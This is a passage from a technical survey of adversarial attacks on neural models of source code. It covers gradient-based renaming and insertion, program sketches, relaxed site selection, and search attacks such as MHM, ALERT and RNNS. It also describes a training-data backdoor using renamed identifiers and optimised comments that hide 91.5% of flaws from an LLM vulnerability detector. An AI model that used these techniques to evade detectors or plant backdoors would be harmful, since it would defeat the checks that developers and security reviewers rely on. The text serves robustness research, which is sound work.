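| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
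| Rewrite `true` or `false` | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a `while` loop once | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Renaming a local variable is among the weaker attacks here. Against seq2seq, inserting dead code does more than three times as much damage, and wrapping code in a try-catch block does more than four times as much.

The stronger attacks still depend heavily on names. The wrapper catches any error the method raises and passes it on, and its blank is the name of the variable that holds the error. The wrapper lowers seq2seq's score by 2.5 points with a random name and by 9.4 with a name chosen by gradient, so the choice of name accounts for most of the effect. The dead code is a declaration that never runs, and its blank is the name of the declared variable. Unrolling a loop, the only change without a blank, has almost no effect, so the table mainly compares places to put a chosen word.

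Part of the difference from code2vec probably comes from which methods an attacker can change. An attacker can add a print statement or a wrapper to any method, but many short Java methods have no local variable to rename. Yefet and colleagues removed methods without a variable or parameter from their test, whereas Ramakrishnan and colleagues' averages appear to include them. If only half of the methods had a local variable, an average drop of 2.2 would mean a drop of 4.4 for those that did. The same problem affects changes to `while` loops, which many methods also lack.

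This can't explain everything, because renaming a field does more damage to seq2seq than renaming a local variable, even though many methods use no field. Field names may be more informative. In a method that consists of `return this.name;`, the field name is almost enough to infer the method's name, `getName`.

The choice of site also matters, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues pick one variable at random and it may occur only twice. They also take a single gradient step and accept the top-ranked name, whereas DAMP tests up to six names on code2vec. The shorter search weakens all the gradient attacks in the table, so it helps explain why the drops are small but not why renaming ranks below insertion.

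The models' vocabularies also differ. An attacker targeting code2vec chooses among whole names, whereas Ramakrishnan and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 15,000 subwords, and the attacker fills each blank with only one. Using a single subword may greatly understate what renaming can do to code2seq, because a word repeated five times did far more damage than a single one in Springer and colleagues' *STRATA* attack.

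Finally, code2vec averages over a set of paths and ignores their order, while seq2seq reads the program from start to finish. Inserted code may do more harm to a model that depends on order, particularly at the start of the method. In Li and colleagues' 2022 tests of Transformers, irrelevant code at the front of a Java program reduced code-search performance by 42.67%, compared with 25.31% in the middle and 15.95% at the end. No experiment changes the model, the vocabulary and the choice of site one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

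### How the ranking depends on the task

Li and colleagues compared whole classes of changes on code search, completion and summarisation. The table gives the percentage drop in performance for Transformers that read only the token sequence. Search and completion are scored by how highly the model ranks the right answer, and summarisation by word overlap with a human-written summary (BLEU).

| Task | Language | Renaming | Inserting or deleting | Restructuring blocks |
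|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code search | Java | 42.21 | 26.77 | 0.52 |
| Code search | Python | 38.22 | 23.34 | 0.49 |
| Code completion | Java | 9.54 | 10.62 | 0.81 |
| Code completion | Python | 8.73 | 12.45 | 0.65 |
| Summarisation | Java | 8.02 | 5.31 | a rise of 0.81 |
| Summarisation | Python | 4.83 | 5.21 | 0.90 |

Renaming is much more effective than the other transformations only in code search. In this experiment it covers function and class names, which often share words with the query, so replacing them with placeholders removes some of the best evidence for a match. An attack limited to local variables would probably be less effective. Li and colleagues also tested each type of transformation only on the programs it could change, so the columns cover different sets of programs.

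A model's design can change which attack does more damage. These Transformers recorded each token's absolute position, which shifts when someone inserts code earlier in the program. When Li and colleagues used relative positions instead, the damage from insertions and deletions in Java completion fell from 10.62% to 5.37%, but the damage from renaming stayed about the same, at 9.81%. Giving the model the syntax tree reduced the damage from insertions and deletions to 3.31%, while renaming still did 8.81%. Renaming may not be the strongest attack on a given model, but it stayed effective under design changes that greatly weakened insertions and deletions.

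Restructuring did little harm in Li and colleagues' tests, but it can matter more when a model has to edit the code. In *Consistent or Sensitive?*, Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026) tested five tools that revise Java methods in response to a reviewer's comment. They applied nine kinds of change to control flow, data flow and names, one at a time. The rate of correct revisions fell by up to 45.3%. The largest drops came from reordering or rewriting existing control flow and from changing how variables receive and pass on their values. Changes close to the lines the reviewer had commented on did the most harm.

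Part of this effect may come from the scoring. A revision counted as correct only if it matched the expected code exactly, so a tool that fixed the problem but also tidied an awkwardly rewritten loop would fail. Pirouzkhah and colleagues also didn't search for the most harmful names. Their results therefore show which ordinary changes disrupt the tools, and a deliberate renaming attack might rank higher.

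### What tests that only rename can miss

Renaming appeals to attackers more for its convenience than its strength. It is easy to automate, usually preserves the program's behavior when applied to local variables, and gives the attacker a huge number of candidate names to rank by gradient. Those are good reasons to start with renaming, but a model that withstands it may still fail on other changes to the code.

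Different programs have different weak points, so a test that tries only one kind of change will overlook some of them. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, seq2seq's F1 score fell by 14.5 points when the attacker could pick whichever of the eight changes raised the loss most for each program. The most effective single kind of change, the try-catch wrapper, lowered it by 9.4 points. For code2seq, the drops were 16.8 and 10.2 points. An attacker can also combine changes, as in the attack from *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026), which alters a program's structure before its names.

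A model that replaces every variable name with the same symbol would pass any test that only renames variables, but an inserted print statement could still change its answer. Tests limited to names also leave out much of what programmers do when they tidy up code. Asgari and colleagues list replacing library calls, editing comments and restructuring whole functions as changes that resemble real maintenance but that researchers have hardly studied.

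## Optimising the blanks in an otherwise fixed program

An attacker can use gradients to rank new names for a variable because the model's input has an entry for every name, but it has none for changes like "insert a print statement here" or "wrap this method in a try-catch block". For these, the attacker first makes the change with an ordinary program-rewriting tool, leaving a blank wherever the new code contains a name or string that could be almost anything, and then uses gradients to fill the blanks.

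Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a program with blanks a program sketch. Suppose an attacker renames `best` in the method `max` and adds a print statement at the top. The sketch is:

```java
int max(int a, int b) {
    System.out.println("?2");
    int ?1 = a;
    if (b > ?1) ?1 = b;
    return ?1;
}
```

The blank `?1` is the same name in all four places, and `?2` can hold any ordinary text. The tool edits the syntax tree, so the brackets balance and the declarations are in order before the attacker computes any gradient. With any legal, unused name in `?1`, the method returns the larger integer. It also prints a line that the original didn't, which another program could detect, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues count print statements as harmless.

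### Trying the sequences one by one

Their attack takes a set of transformation sequences, each up to a fixed length, and proceeds as follows:

1. Apply one sequence to the program's syntax tree to get a sketch.
2. Put a placeholder in each blank and compute the gradient of the loss there, adding up the gradients wherever the same blank occurs.
3. Take one step on each blank's one-hot vector, as DAMP does for a variable, and write in the token with the largest entry.
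4. Run the model on the completed program and record the loss.
5. Repeat this for the other sequences and keep the program with the highest loss.

The attacker uses the gradient only to choose tokens, and chooses among sequences of changes by trying them, computing a separate gradient for each. Ramakrishnan and colleagues sampled only ten of the 32,768 sequences of five changes, so their results may understate the effect that five changes can have.

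Different blanks must receive different names. If a sequence renamed both parameters of `max` and `data` had the highest gradient score for each, the method would have two parameters called `data` and wouldn't compile. The order in which blanks are filled can therefore matter. Suppose `data` and `tmp` score 2 and 1 for one blank, and 1.5 and 1.4 for another. Using `data` for the first blank and `tmp` for the second gives a total of 3.4, while the reverse gives only 2.5. The assignment algorithm that Wang and colleagues use would find the better combination.

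Ramakrishnan and colleagues also wanted to train models on attacked programs, which means attacking the same programs repeatedly as the weights change. Parsing a program and rewriting its tree is slow and happens outside the neural network. Since the sketches depend only on the program, they prepare them before training and fill the blanks during it, when the best names change with the weights. The number of sketches they can store then limits the attack. Storing ten sketches for each of 100,000 programs takes a million sketches, whereas covering every sequence of five transformations would take about 3.3 billion.

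### Choosing the places along with the tokens

Each transformation is still applied at a random place in the program, so the attack may rename a variable that hardly affects the model's prediction. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, give the example of a Python method whose name the model correctly predicts as "call". Renaming the loop variable `key` to `save` didn't change the prediction, but renaming a different variable might have.

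Srikant and colleagues make the choice of place part of the optimisation. They call each place where a transformation can apply a site, and illustrate the idea with a tiny function:

```python
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

The example program has five sites where an attacker can rename `b`, rename `r`, or insert a print statement before, between or after the two assignments. In the illustration, the attack renames `b` to `world` and adds `print("set")` at the end, and the model predicts "delete" instead of "foo".

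To express every such attack in one formula, they write the program P as a list of one-hot vectors, with extra positions for the possible insertions. A vector z has a 1 at each position that the attack changes and a 0 elsewhere. For each position i, a one-hot vector uᵢ over the vocabulary gives the new token. The attacked program is

P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u

At position i, this means P′ᵢ = (1 − zᵢ)Pᵢ + zᵢuᵢ, which is the old token if zᵢ = 0 and the new one if zᵢ = 1. In the example, z is 1 at both occurrences of `b`, where u is `world`, and at the last insertion point, where u is `set`. Han and colleagues' mask for renaming has a similar form, but it marks every identifier, while here the attack decides what to mark.

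The attacker can change at most k sites, which Srikant and colleagues write as

z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ ≤ k

Read literally, this counts occurrences instead of sites, so renaming `b` would exceed a limit of k = 1. The limit works as intended if z has one entry per site, shared by all of the variable's occurrences.

The attacker looks for the z and u that minimise an attack loss ℓ, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Trying every combination is infeasible because, with 20 sites, a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens and a limit of five changes, there are about 10²⁵ ways to make exactly five.

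### Relaxing both choices

Srikant and colleagues therefore relax the problem so that each zᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1 and each uᵢ any set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. A site can then be 40% selected, and its new token can be a mixture of several names. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had already used this relaxation to decide which links an attacker should add to a graph or remove from it. That problem was simpler because each link is a yes-or-no choice, with no token to pick.

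After the relaxation, PGD can update both variables:

z ← Π( z − α ∇_z ℓ )

u ← Π( u − α ∇_u ℓ )

As before, α is the step size and Π the projection. The embedding layer shows what drives these updates. Let eᵢ be the old token's embedding, Eᵀuᵢ the embedding of the current mixture, and gᵢ the gradient of ℓ with respect to the embedding that the model receives at site i. Then

∂ℓ/∂zᵢ = gᵢ · (Eᵀuᵢ − eᵢ)

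∂ℓ/∂uᵢ = zᵢ E gᵢ

The first line estimates what the attacker gains by moving from the old token to the current mixture. The second is the familiar score for every name in the vocabulary, multiplied by zᵢ. The choice of site and the choice of token therefore depend on each other. If zᵢ is 0, the site gives no gradient for improving its token, and if the token is bad, the estimated gain from selecting the site is low. As a result, the attack can drop a promising site before it has found a good name for it.

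A gradient step usually breaks the rule that the weights in uᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. For example, a step might give three names the weights (0.9, 0.5, −0.2), which add up to 1.2. The projection finds the nearest permitted weights by subtracting the same number from every entry and setting negative results to 0, with the number chosen so that the final weights add up to 1. Here that number is 0.2, which gives (0.7, 0.3, −0.4) and then (0.7, 0.3, 0). Setting the negative entry to 0 and rescaling the others would instead give about (0.64, 0.36, 0), which is slightly further from (0.9, 0.5, −0.2). Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, point out that the projection problem always has exactly one solution.

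The rule for z differs because its entries only have to add up to at most k. The projection first clips each entry to the range from 0 to 1, and subtracts the same number from every entry only if the total is still too large. With k = 2, the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) is unchanged. With k = 1, it becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0). The appendix to Srikant and colleagues' paper swaps the rules for z and u, but Xu and colleagues give the "at most k" rule correctly, with a proof.

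### From mixtures back to names

The weights (0.7, 0.3, 0) still don't specify a program. Suppose the three names are `idx`, `data` and `tmp` from the earlier four-name example, and the attacker wants to rename `sum`. The mixture's embedding is

0.7 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.3 × (0, 2) = (0.56, 1.02)

With the curved loss from that example, this vector raises the loss for the correct answer by 1.24 − 0.617, or about 0.62. If the threshold for changing the model's answer is again 0.6, the mixture succeeds, while `idx` (0.5) and `data` (0) each fail on their own.

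A neural network's loss generally doesn't change linearly between two names' embeddings, so the mixture's effect need not equal the weighted average of the two names' effects, which here is 0.35. Mixtures have an advantage over the freely moving vectors used with nearest-neighbour rounding because they always lie between the embeddings of real names. But the model may never have received a vector from that region in training, and it can respond to a mixture differently from how it responds to any of the names.

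Srikant and colleagues convert the weights back to real tokens by treating them as probabilities. A draw from (0.7, 0.3, 0) gives `idx` with probability 0.7 and `data` with probability 0.3. They draw the sites in the same way, which can select more than the limit of k sites. If z is (0.6, 0.4, 0) and k is 1, independent draws select both sites 24% of the time, one site 52% and neither 24%. In their graph attack, Xu and colleagues draw repeatedly and, among the draws within the limit, keep the one with the lowest attack loss.

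Repeated draws can also find a good name that has a low weight. A name with probability 0.3 will appear at least once in ten draws about 97% of the time. Repeated draws can't help when every name in the mixture fails, as in the example.

An attacker can also try to keep the mixtures close to single tokens throughout the optimisation. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) applies the same relaxation to ordinary text. It notes that the projection already sets many weights to exactly 0, as it did for `tmp`, and adds a second projection that limits how evenly the remaining weight can spread. It measures this spread with the Gini index, commonly defined as 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. The index is 0 for a single token, 0.42 for (0.7, 0.3, 0) and 0.5 for an even mixture of two.

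### Alternating steps and added noise

Updating z and u together, which Srikant and colleagues call joint optimisation, can get stuck at a poor solution. Their alternative, alternating optimisation, improves z with u fixed, then u with the new z fixed, and repeats. One round takes about twice as much computation as one joint step, but alternating optimisation needed only three rounds where joint optimisation needed nearly ten steps. The gradient formulas show that alternating doesn't remove the dependence between sites and tokens, so its advantage has to be established by experiment.

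Srikant and colleagues also found that the attack loss changes abruptly between nearby points, which makes the gradient at any one point a poor guide. They smooth it by adding random noise and averaging:

ℓ_smooth(z, u) = average of ℓ(z + μξ, u + μτ)

The vectors ξ and τ are random points in a ball of radius 1, and μ is 0.01. A sharp local bump affects only some of the noisy copies, so it has less influence on the average. In practice, the attack uses ten noisy copies and adds noise only to u, because smoothing the token choice helped most.

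For the method named "call", the attack that could choose its site renamed the parameter `a` to `copies` instead of changing `key`, but the prediction still didn't change. With smoothing, it renamed `a` to `datetime`, and the model predicted "create".

The size of the effect is somewhat surprising, because a noise vector of length 0.01 spread over a vocabulary of 15,000 changes a typical entry by less than 0.0001. The paper's practical version of the formula adds up the ten losses without dividing by ten. If the code does the same, smoothing makes each gradient step about ten times as long, which could account for some of the improvement.

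### Results on Python and Java functions

Srikant and colleagues tested the attacks on a seq2seq model that predicts a function's name one word at a time. They used about 2,800 Python functions and 2,300 Java functions whose full names the model had predicted correctly. The attack could rename local variables, parameters and fields, rewrite `true` and `false`, and insert print statements and dead code.

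They count success per output word. If the model predicts "get item" for a function called `set_item`, the attack has changed one of two words and scores 50%, although the whole predicted name is wrong. At a success rate of 30%, the share of functions given a wrong name could therefore be higher than 30% if the errors are spread thinly over many functions, or lower if they are concentrated in functions with long names.

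The baseline is the gradient attack of Ramakrishnan and colleagues with randomly chosen sites. The table gives the percentage of output words that each attack changed.

| Attack | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites and tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Baseline | 19.87 | 37.50 | 22.93 | 33.16 |
| Joint | 23.32 | 41.95 | 23.26 | 33.65 |
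| Alternating | 23.16 | 43.53 | 25.95 | 33.41 |
| Joint, smoothed | 23.95 | 48.70 | 26.71 | 38.30 |
| Alternating, smoothed | 30.25 | 51.68 | 29.08 | 40.53 |

Alternating optimisation with smoothing is the strongest attack in every column. On Python, its success rate is about 10 percentage points above the baseline with one site and 14 with five. That is 1.5 times the baseline rate with one site and 1.4 times with five. For Java the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.3, so the figure of 1.5 in the paper's summary holds only for Python with one site.

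Choosing the sites contributes less to the gain than smoothing does. Without smoothing, alternating optimisation improves on the baseline by 3.3 and 6.0 points on Python, and smoothing adds another 7.1 and 8.2. On Java with five sites, choosing the sites adds only 0.25 points and smoothing adds 7.1. Since the noise goes into u, most of the improvement may come from finding better tokens, and random sites with smoothed tokens might do nearly as well, but the table doesn't include that combination.

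The baseline may also be weaker than the attack it represents. Srikant and colleagues describe it as choosing transformations and sites at random and then optimising the tokens. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' own attack compares the completed sketches and keeps the one with the highest loss, so it does not choose the kind of transformation at random. The comparison is a fair test of the benefit of choosing sites by gradient instead of at random, but it is weaker evidence of how the new attack compares with a full search over sketches.

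The zeros in the first row are hard to reconcile with other experiments. Random names did measurable damage in tests by both Ramakrishnan and colleagues and Yefet and colleagues, so random changes at five sites should alter at least a few words in more than 2,000 functions. The gap between random and optimised changes is probably real, but somewhat smaller than it appears from these figures.

Letting the attack change more sites brings diminishing returns. In Python, the strongest attack changed about 50% of the output words with five sites and 60% with 20. Srikant and colleagues also trained the model with placeholders for variable and parameter names, so it never learned to use informative names. The attack still changed 31.43% of the output words with one site and 48.54% with five.

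Despite these gains, several of the same researchers later went back to random sites. In *CLAWSAT*, a method for training more robust code models, Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022) choose the tokens by gradient but the sites at random. This may be a reasonable way to save computation when an attack has to run on every batch of training data.

### Changes that don't fit the formula

The formula P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u can only put one token in place of another at a fixed position. An insertion fits because the formula reserves a position for it in advance. Restructured control flow doesn't fit. Compare these two loops:

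```java
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) s += i;

int i = 0; while (i < n) { s += i; i++; }
```

Rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop moves the increment and adds brackets, and the attacker has to make all of these edits together. The attacker also can't relax the choice by mixing the two versions position by position, because that would blend `for` with `int` and an opening bracket with `i`. A sketch can handle the change, since the attacker rewrites the loop before filling any blanks, but the attacker then has to try each rewritten version separately.

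Srikant and colleagues left out two of the earlier paper's eight transformations, unrolling a loop and wrapping a method in a try-catch block, because they say these resemble the other insertions, have a negligible effect and would add variables to optimise. But in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' measurements on Java, adding the try-catch block damaged seq2seq more than any other single change.

The formula also doesn't prevent two variables from receiving the same name. Its constraints limit the number of sites and require one token per site, but they don't require tokens at different sites to differ or to be legal names. Anyone who uses the formula has to enforce these rules separately.

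### Later attacks with blanks

Some later attacks build such rules into the relaxation. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, plant a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data with renamed identifiers, so that the model later gives the attacker's chosen output whenever certain names appear. They optimise the names of all identifiers in a program at once, giving weight only to tokens that are valid in names. A penalty in the loss discourages inconsistent renaming.

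They also change how the mixtures arise. If π is the current set of probabilities for a blank, the model receives the mixture

softmax( (log π + g) / τ )

where g is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and τ is a positive number called the temperature. With this particular noise, the largest entry falls on each token exactly as often as π says it should. A low temperature then pushes the mixture towards that token. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would become about 0.84 and 0.16 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.9998 and 0.0002 at 0.1. The attack therefore spends its optimisation on inputs that resemble the single names it will draw at the end, which should reduce the gap between the mixture and the final program. Very low temperatures have a drawback, because the gradients become erratic as the mixture approaches a hard choice.

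Chang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for choosing each name separately and ignoring how the names interact. Wang and colleagues deliberately choose tokens separately. In a first-order estimate, the effects of replacements at different positions add up, so choosing the best replacement for each token gives the best combination, apart from the rule against duplicate names. The estimate misses interactions because it leaves out curvature. Wang and colleagues partly compensate by running the calculation five times, each time from the latest version of the code, and keeping the version most similar to the query.

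No experiment compares the two approaches directly. Chang and colleagues' backdoor worked 80.1% of the time on average when the victim's training data came from a different source, which they report as 12.4% better than the best earlier attack with adaptive names. But they also used a special method to train the model on which they computed the attack, so the joint choice of names may account for only part of the difference.

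An attack can also optimise the blanks without using mixtures. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) restricts changes to names, comments, inactive preprocessor text and branches that never run. Its attack uses gradients to propose changes to a string of real tokens, so it never has to convert a mixture back. In one comparison, random tokens in a comment hid 13.2% of the flaws that a detector had found, while an optimised string hid 91.5%.

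Even when an attack changes only fixed blanks in a program, the result may be invalid. Sun and colleagues found that, of the functions that compiled before the attack, 90.9% still compiled after an identifier was renamed. All still compiled after the attacks that used comments, preprocessor text and dead branches.

Most attacks that restructure control flow no longer use gradients. *HogVul* (2026) alternates between renaming variables and rewriting structures such as loops and conditionals, so each step can build on the changes made in the previous one. It picks structures at random, favouring those that are frequent or important to the model. The attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* restructures the program first, then replaces identifiers one at a time by greedy search.

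## Searching among valid programs without gradients

An attacker can make a behaviour-preserving change to a program, run the model on the result, and keep the change if the model becomes less confident in the right answer. Every candidate is a valid program, so the attacker never has to turn a perturbed vector back into code. The attacker also needs only the model's outputs, which are often all that a remotely hosted model provides. Capozzi and colleagues' Spatial Greedy works this way, and it usually beat their gradient attack on compiled code.

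These attacks differ in where the candidate changes come from and how the attacker searches through them. Both choices matter because the attacker can test only a tiny share of the possible programs. Most of the attacks below make a few hundred to a few thousand queries (runs of the model).

### Code transformations and tree search

Quiring and colleagues attacked models that identify a program's author from coding style. A programmer might use such an attack to stay anonymous, or to make malware look like someone else's work. The attack uses 36 automatic transformations for C++ programs. Some rewrite a `for` loop as a `while` loop or replace the output command `cout` with the older `printf`, and others change types or names.

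A single transformation often leaves the model's scores unchanged, so an attacker who always makes the best single change can get stuck. Quiring and colleagues instead used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from the Go program AlphaGo. The root of the tree is the original program, each edge is a transformation, and each node is the program that results. The search repeats four steps:

1. Walk down the tree to a program that the search hasn't evaluated yet, favouring branches that have scored well or that it has rarely visited.
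2. From there, try several sequences of up to five transformations and query the model on each result.
3. Add the new programs to the tree.
4. Record their scores at every node on the way back to the root.

After a fixed number of rounds, the attack applies whichever first transformation has the best average score and continues from the new program. Suppose rewriting a loop has no effect alone but misleads the model once `printf` replaces `cout`. The loop rewrite's average includes the scores of sequences that begin with it, so the search can find the combination.

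The test used 1,632 programs by 204 people who had all solved the same eight problems in a Google programming contest. Two models attributed 90.4% and 88.4% of the programs to the right author. The attack caused them to misattribute 99.2% and 99.1% of the programs they had attributed correctly, usually by changing fewer than five lines.

In a targeted version of the attack, Quiring and colleagues tried to make each of 20 programmers' code look like the work of each of the others. When the attacker could copy names, constants and type definitions from two further programs by the target programmer, the attack succeeded 77.3% of the time against one model and 81.3% against the other. Without those programs, the rates were 71.2% and 69.1%. Copied or typical names and definitions made up 38% of the transformations used against the first model and 48% against the second.

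The drawback is that someone has to write the transformations for each language. One of the 36 transformations replaces a C++ string with an array of 1,000 characters, which isn't equivalent if the text is longer. Most later gradient-free attacks have relied on renaming.

### Random names and a rule for accepting them

*Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents MHM (Metropolis-Hastings Modifier), which renames identifiers in a program, picking the new names at random. It is based on Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a complicated probability distribution. The sampler proposes moves from one state to another and rejects some of them, so that in the long run it visits each state in proportion to its probability. In MHM, the states are renamed versions of a program. The sampler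 should visit each version in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the right answer, so it favours programs that mislead the model.

Each iteration picks a random variable or function declared in the program and a random new name that the program doesn't already declare. MHM then queries the model on the renamed program, obtains a new probability p′, and accepts the new name with probability

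min( 1, (1 − p′) / (1 − p) )

The general Metropolis-Hastings rule also accounts for how likely the sampler is to propose each move and its reverse. MHM treats these two probabilities as equal, so they cancel.

If a renaming lowers the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, the ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2 and MHM always accepts it. If the renaming raises the confidence to 0.95, the ratio is 0.5 and MHM accepts it half the time. Accepting some bad moves lets the search leave a dead end. But the rule becomes more lenient as the attack gets closer to success. At a confidence of 0.5, MHM accepts a step back to 0.6 with probability 0.8.

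Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on models that classify C and C++ programs by which of 104 programming problems they solve. MHM fooled a network that reads tokens in sequence on 71.3% of 1,000 programs, and one that reads the syntax tree on 92.1%. In one program it renamed `sushu`, romanised Chinese for "prime number", to `maxindex`.

An attack designed for English text, which replaces any word with a similar one, misled the sequence model on 92.5% of programs, a far higher rate than MHM's. But only 11.1% of its misleading programs were valid, while all of MHM's were. Counting only valid programs, its success rate was 10.3%.

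### Names suggested by a language model

Random names can look odd. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which MHM renames a parameter from `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The paper's attack, ALERT, fools the same model with `queue`.

ALERT generates replacement variable names with CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also uses the data flow between variables. Both models were trained to fill in hidden tokens. ALERT splits a name such as `index2dict` into `index`, `2` and `dict`, and uses the model to predict likely replacements for each piece from the surrounding code. For each occurrence of the variable, it joins the predicted pieces into 60 candidate names and keeps the 30 whose vectors are most similar to the original's. It then pools the candidates from all occurrences and removes any that aren't legal names.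 The attacker needs the weights of this public model, but not those of the model under attack.

ALERT searches in two stages. The first is greedy and starts with the most important variables. To measure a variable's importance, ALERT replaces each of its occurrences separately with an "unknown" token, records how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls, and adds up these drops. It then tries every candidate name for the most important variable, keeps the one that lowers the confidence most, and moves on to the next variable.

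A greedy search can miss good combinations. Suppose a vulnerability detector gives the right answer for a program with the variables `size` and `buf`, and its confidence depends on their names as follows:

| New name for `size` | `buf` unchanged | `buf` renamed to `queue` |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| `len` | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| `num` | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The detector changes its answer when the score falls below 0.5. The greedy search keeps `len`, then adds `queue`, and ends at 0.60, so the answer stays the same. The search never tries `num` with `queue`.

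If the greedy stage fails, ALERT starts a genetic search over full lists of new names. Each list in the first population contains one of the greedy stage's best replacements. The search makes new lists by joining the start of one list to the end of another (crossover) or by changing one name at random (mutation), and keeps the lists that lower the model's confidence most. In the example, crossover combines `len` with `queue`, and a mutation from `len` to `num` then succeeds.

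Yang and colleagues also ran MHM with ALERT's candidate names, which separates the effect of the search from the effect of the names. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and task | MHM with ALERT's names | ALERT, greedy stage only | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 35.66 | 49.42 | 53.62 |
| CodeBERT, clones | 20.05 | 23.20 | 27.79 |
| CodeBERT, authorship | 19.27 | 30.28 | 35.78 |
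| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 55.17 | 71.98 | 76.95 |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 3.42 | 6.75 | 7.96 |
| GraphCodeBERT, authorship | 32.11 | 46.79 | 61.47 |

Most of the improvement over MHM comes from the greedy stage. The genetic stage adds about five percentage points on average for CodeBERT and seven for GraphCodeBERT, but it needs many more queries. It creates 64 new lists per round for ten rounds or five rounds per variable, whichever is more. For a program with five variables and 30 candidates for each, that is up to 1,600 queries, compared with roughly 150 for the greedy stage.

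### The cost of natural names

MHM does much better than ALERT when it uses its own random names. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five attacks on three pre-trained models, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. The table averages the results over clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarisation.

| Attack | Source of changes | Success (%) | Queries | Minutes |
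|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random names | 57.83 | 1,614 | 4.39 |
| WIR-Random | Random names | 38.77 | 213 | 0.52 |
| ACCENT | Names with similar embeddings | 36.40 | 160 | 2.75 |
| ALERT | Names from a language model | 20.32 | 1,946 | 4.31 |
| StyleTransfer | Structural rewrites, no renaming | 12.12 | 446 | 14.72 |

WIR-Random ranks variables by importance, much as ALERT does, then tries random names for each in turn without returning to earlier ones. It succeeds almost twice as often as ALERT with about a ninth of the queries. Restricting the names to ones that fit the context therefore seems to lower ALERT's success rate far more than its thorough search raises it. Du and colleagues conclude that a higher success rate generally takes more queries, but ALERT doesn't fit that pattern, partly because successful attacks stop early while failed ones use their whole query budget.

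MHM's query count also reflects how Du and colleagues ran it. The published algorithm tests one new name per iteration, so 100 iterations would need about 100 queries. Their version allowed 100 iterations with 30 candidate names in each, and its average of 1,614 queries implies that it queried the model on many of those names.

Du and colleagues also looked at which identifiers are worth changing. MHM attacks on CodeBERT's clone detection succeeded on up to 26.05% of programs when they changed only names in `for` statements, but on at most 11.26% when they changed only names in `return` statements. For summarisation, the function's own name and parameters mattered most, with success rates of up to 88.81%. These comparisons cover different sets of programs, since many programs have no `for` loop.

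Their own attack, BeamAttack, uses these findings to decide which groups of identifiers to try first. It then applies beam search, which keeps several of the best partial solutions instead of only one. In the example with `size` and `buf`, a beam of width 2 would keep both `len` and `num`, try `queue` with each, and succeed without a genetic search.

### A search direction through real names

RNNS (Representation Nearest Neighbor Search), developed by a different team, Zhang and colleagues, collects variable names from public code. It selects which names to try next using their vectors from the team's variable-name encoder, introduced in the discussion of rounding and written E below. Computing these vectors takes no queries.

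RNNS first ranks the program's variables. It gives each variable 16 short test names in turn and measures how much the model's probabilities vary. The variables that cause the most variation come first.

For each variable, RNNS then works in rounds. Let n be the best name so far and m the best name before that. RNNS keeps a running average d of the direction in which improvements have pointed, and adds it to the current name's vector to get a search seed s:

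d ← (1 − α) d + α (E(n) − E(m))

s = E(n) + d

The constant α is 0.2. RNNS takes the 60 names with vectors most similar to s, queries the model on each, and keeps any name that reduces the model's confidence in the right answer below its previous lowest value. It runs for up to six rounds per variable.

Suppose the variable is `count`, with the vector (1, 0). RNNS has no search direction at first, so it tries the names closest to `count`. If `counter`, at (0.9, 0.3), is the only one to lower the confidence, the direction of improvement is (−0.1, 0.3). The running average becomes (−0.02, 0.06) and the new seed is (0.88, 0.36). If none of the names near that seed helps, the same calculation gives a seed of (0.864, 0.408), a little further along the same line.

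The seed usually matches no existing name, like the perturbed embeddings in a gradient attack. RNNS uses it only to rank existing names, then evaluates each name by running the model on the renamed program. Rounding therefore can't undo a successful attack, although a poor seed can waste queries.

RNNS also requires the new name to resemble the old one. The cosine similarity of their vectors must be above 0.85, and their lengths must differ by fewer than four characters. Even so, RNNS had a higher success rate than MHM and ALERT on all 18 models in the experiments. The table shows the success rates in percent and the average number of queries for the six models based on CodeBERT. In the last three tasks, the model identifies which problem a program solves.

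| Task | ALERT | MHM | RNNS | ALERT, queries | MHM, queries | RNNS, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 28.67 | 39.66 | 46.50 | 2,155 | 972 | 666 |
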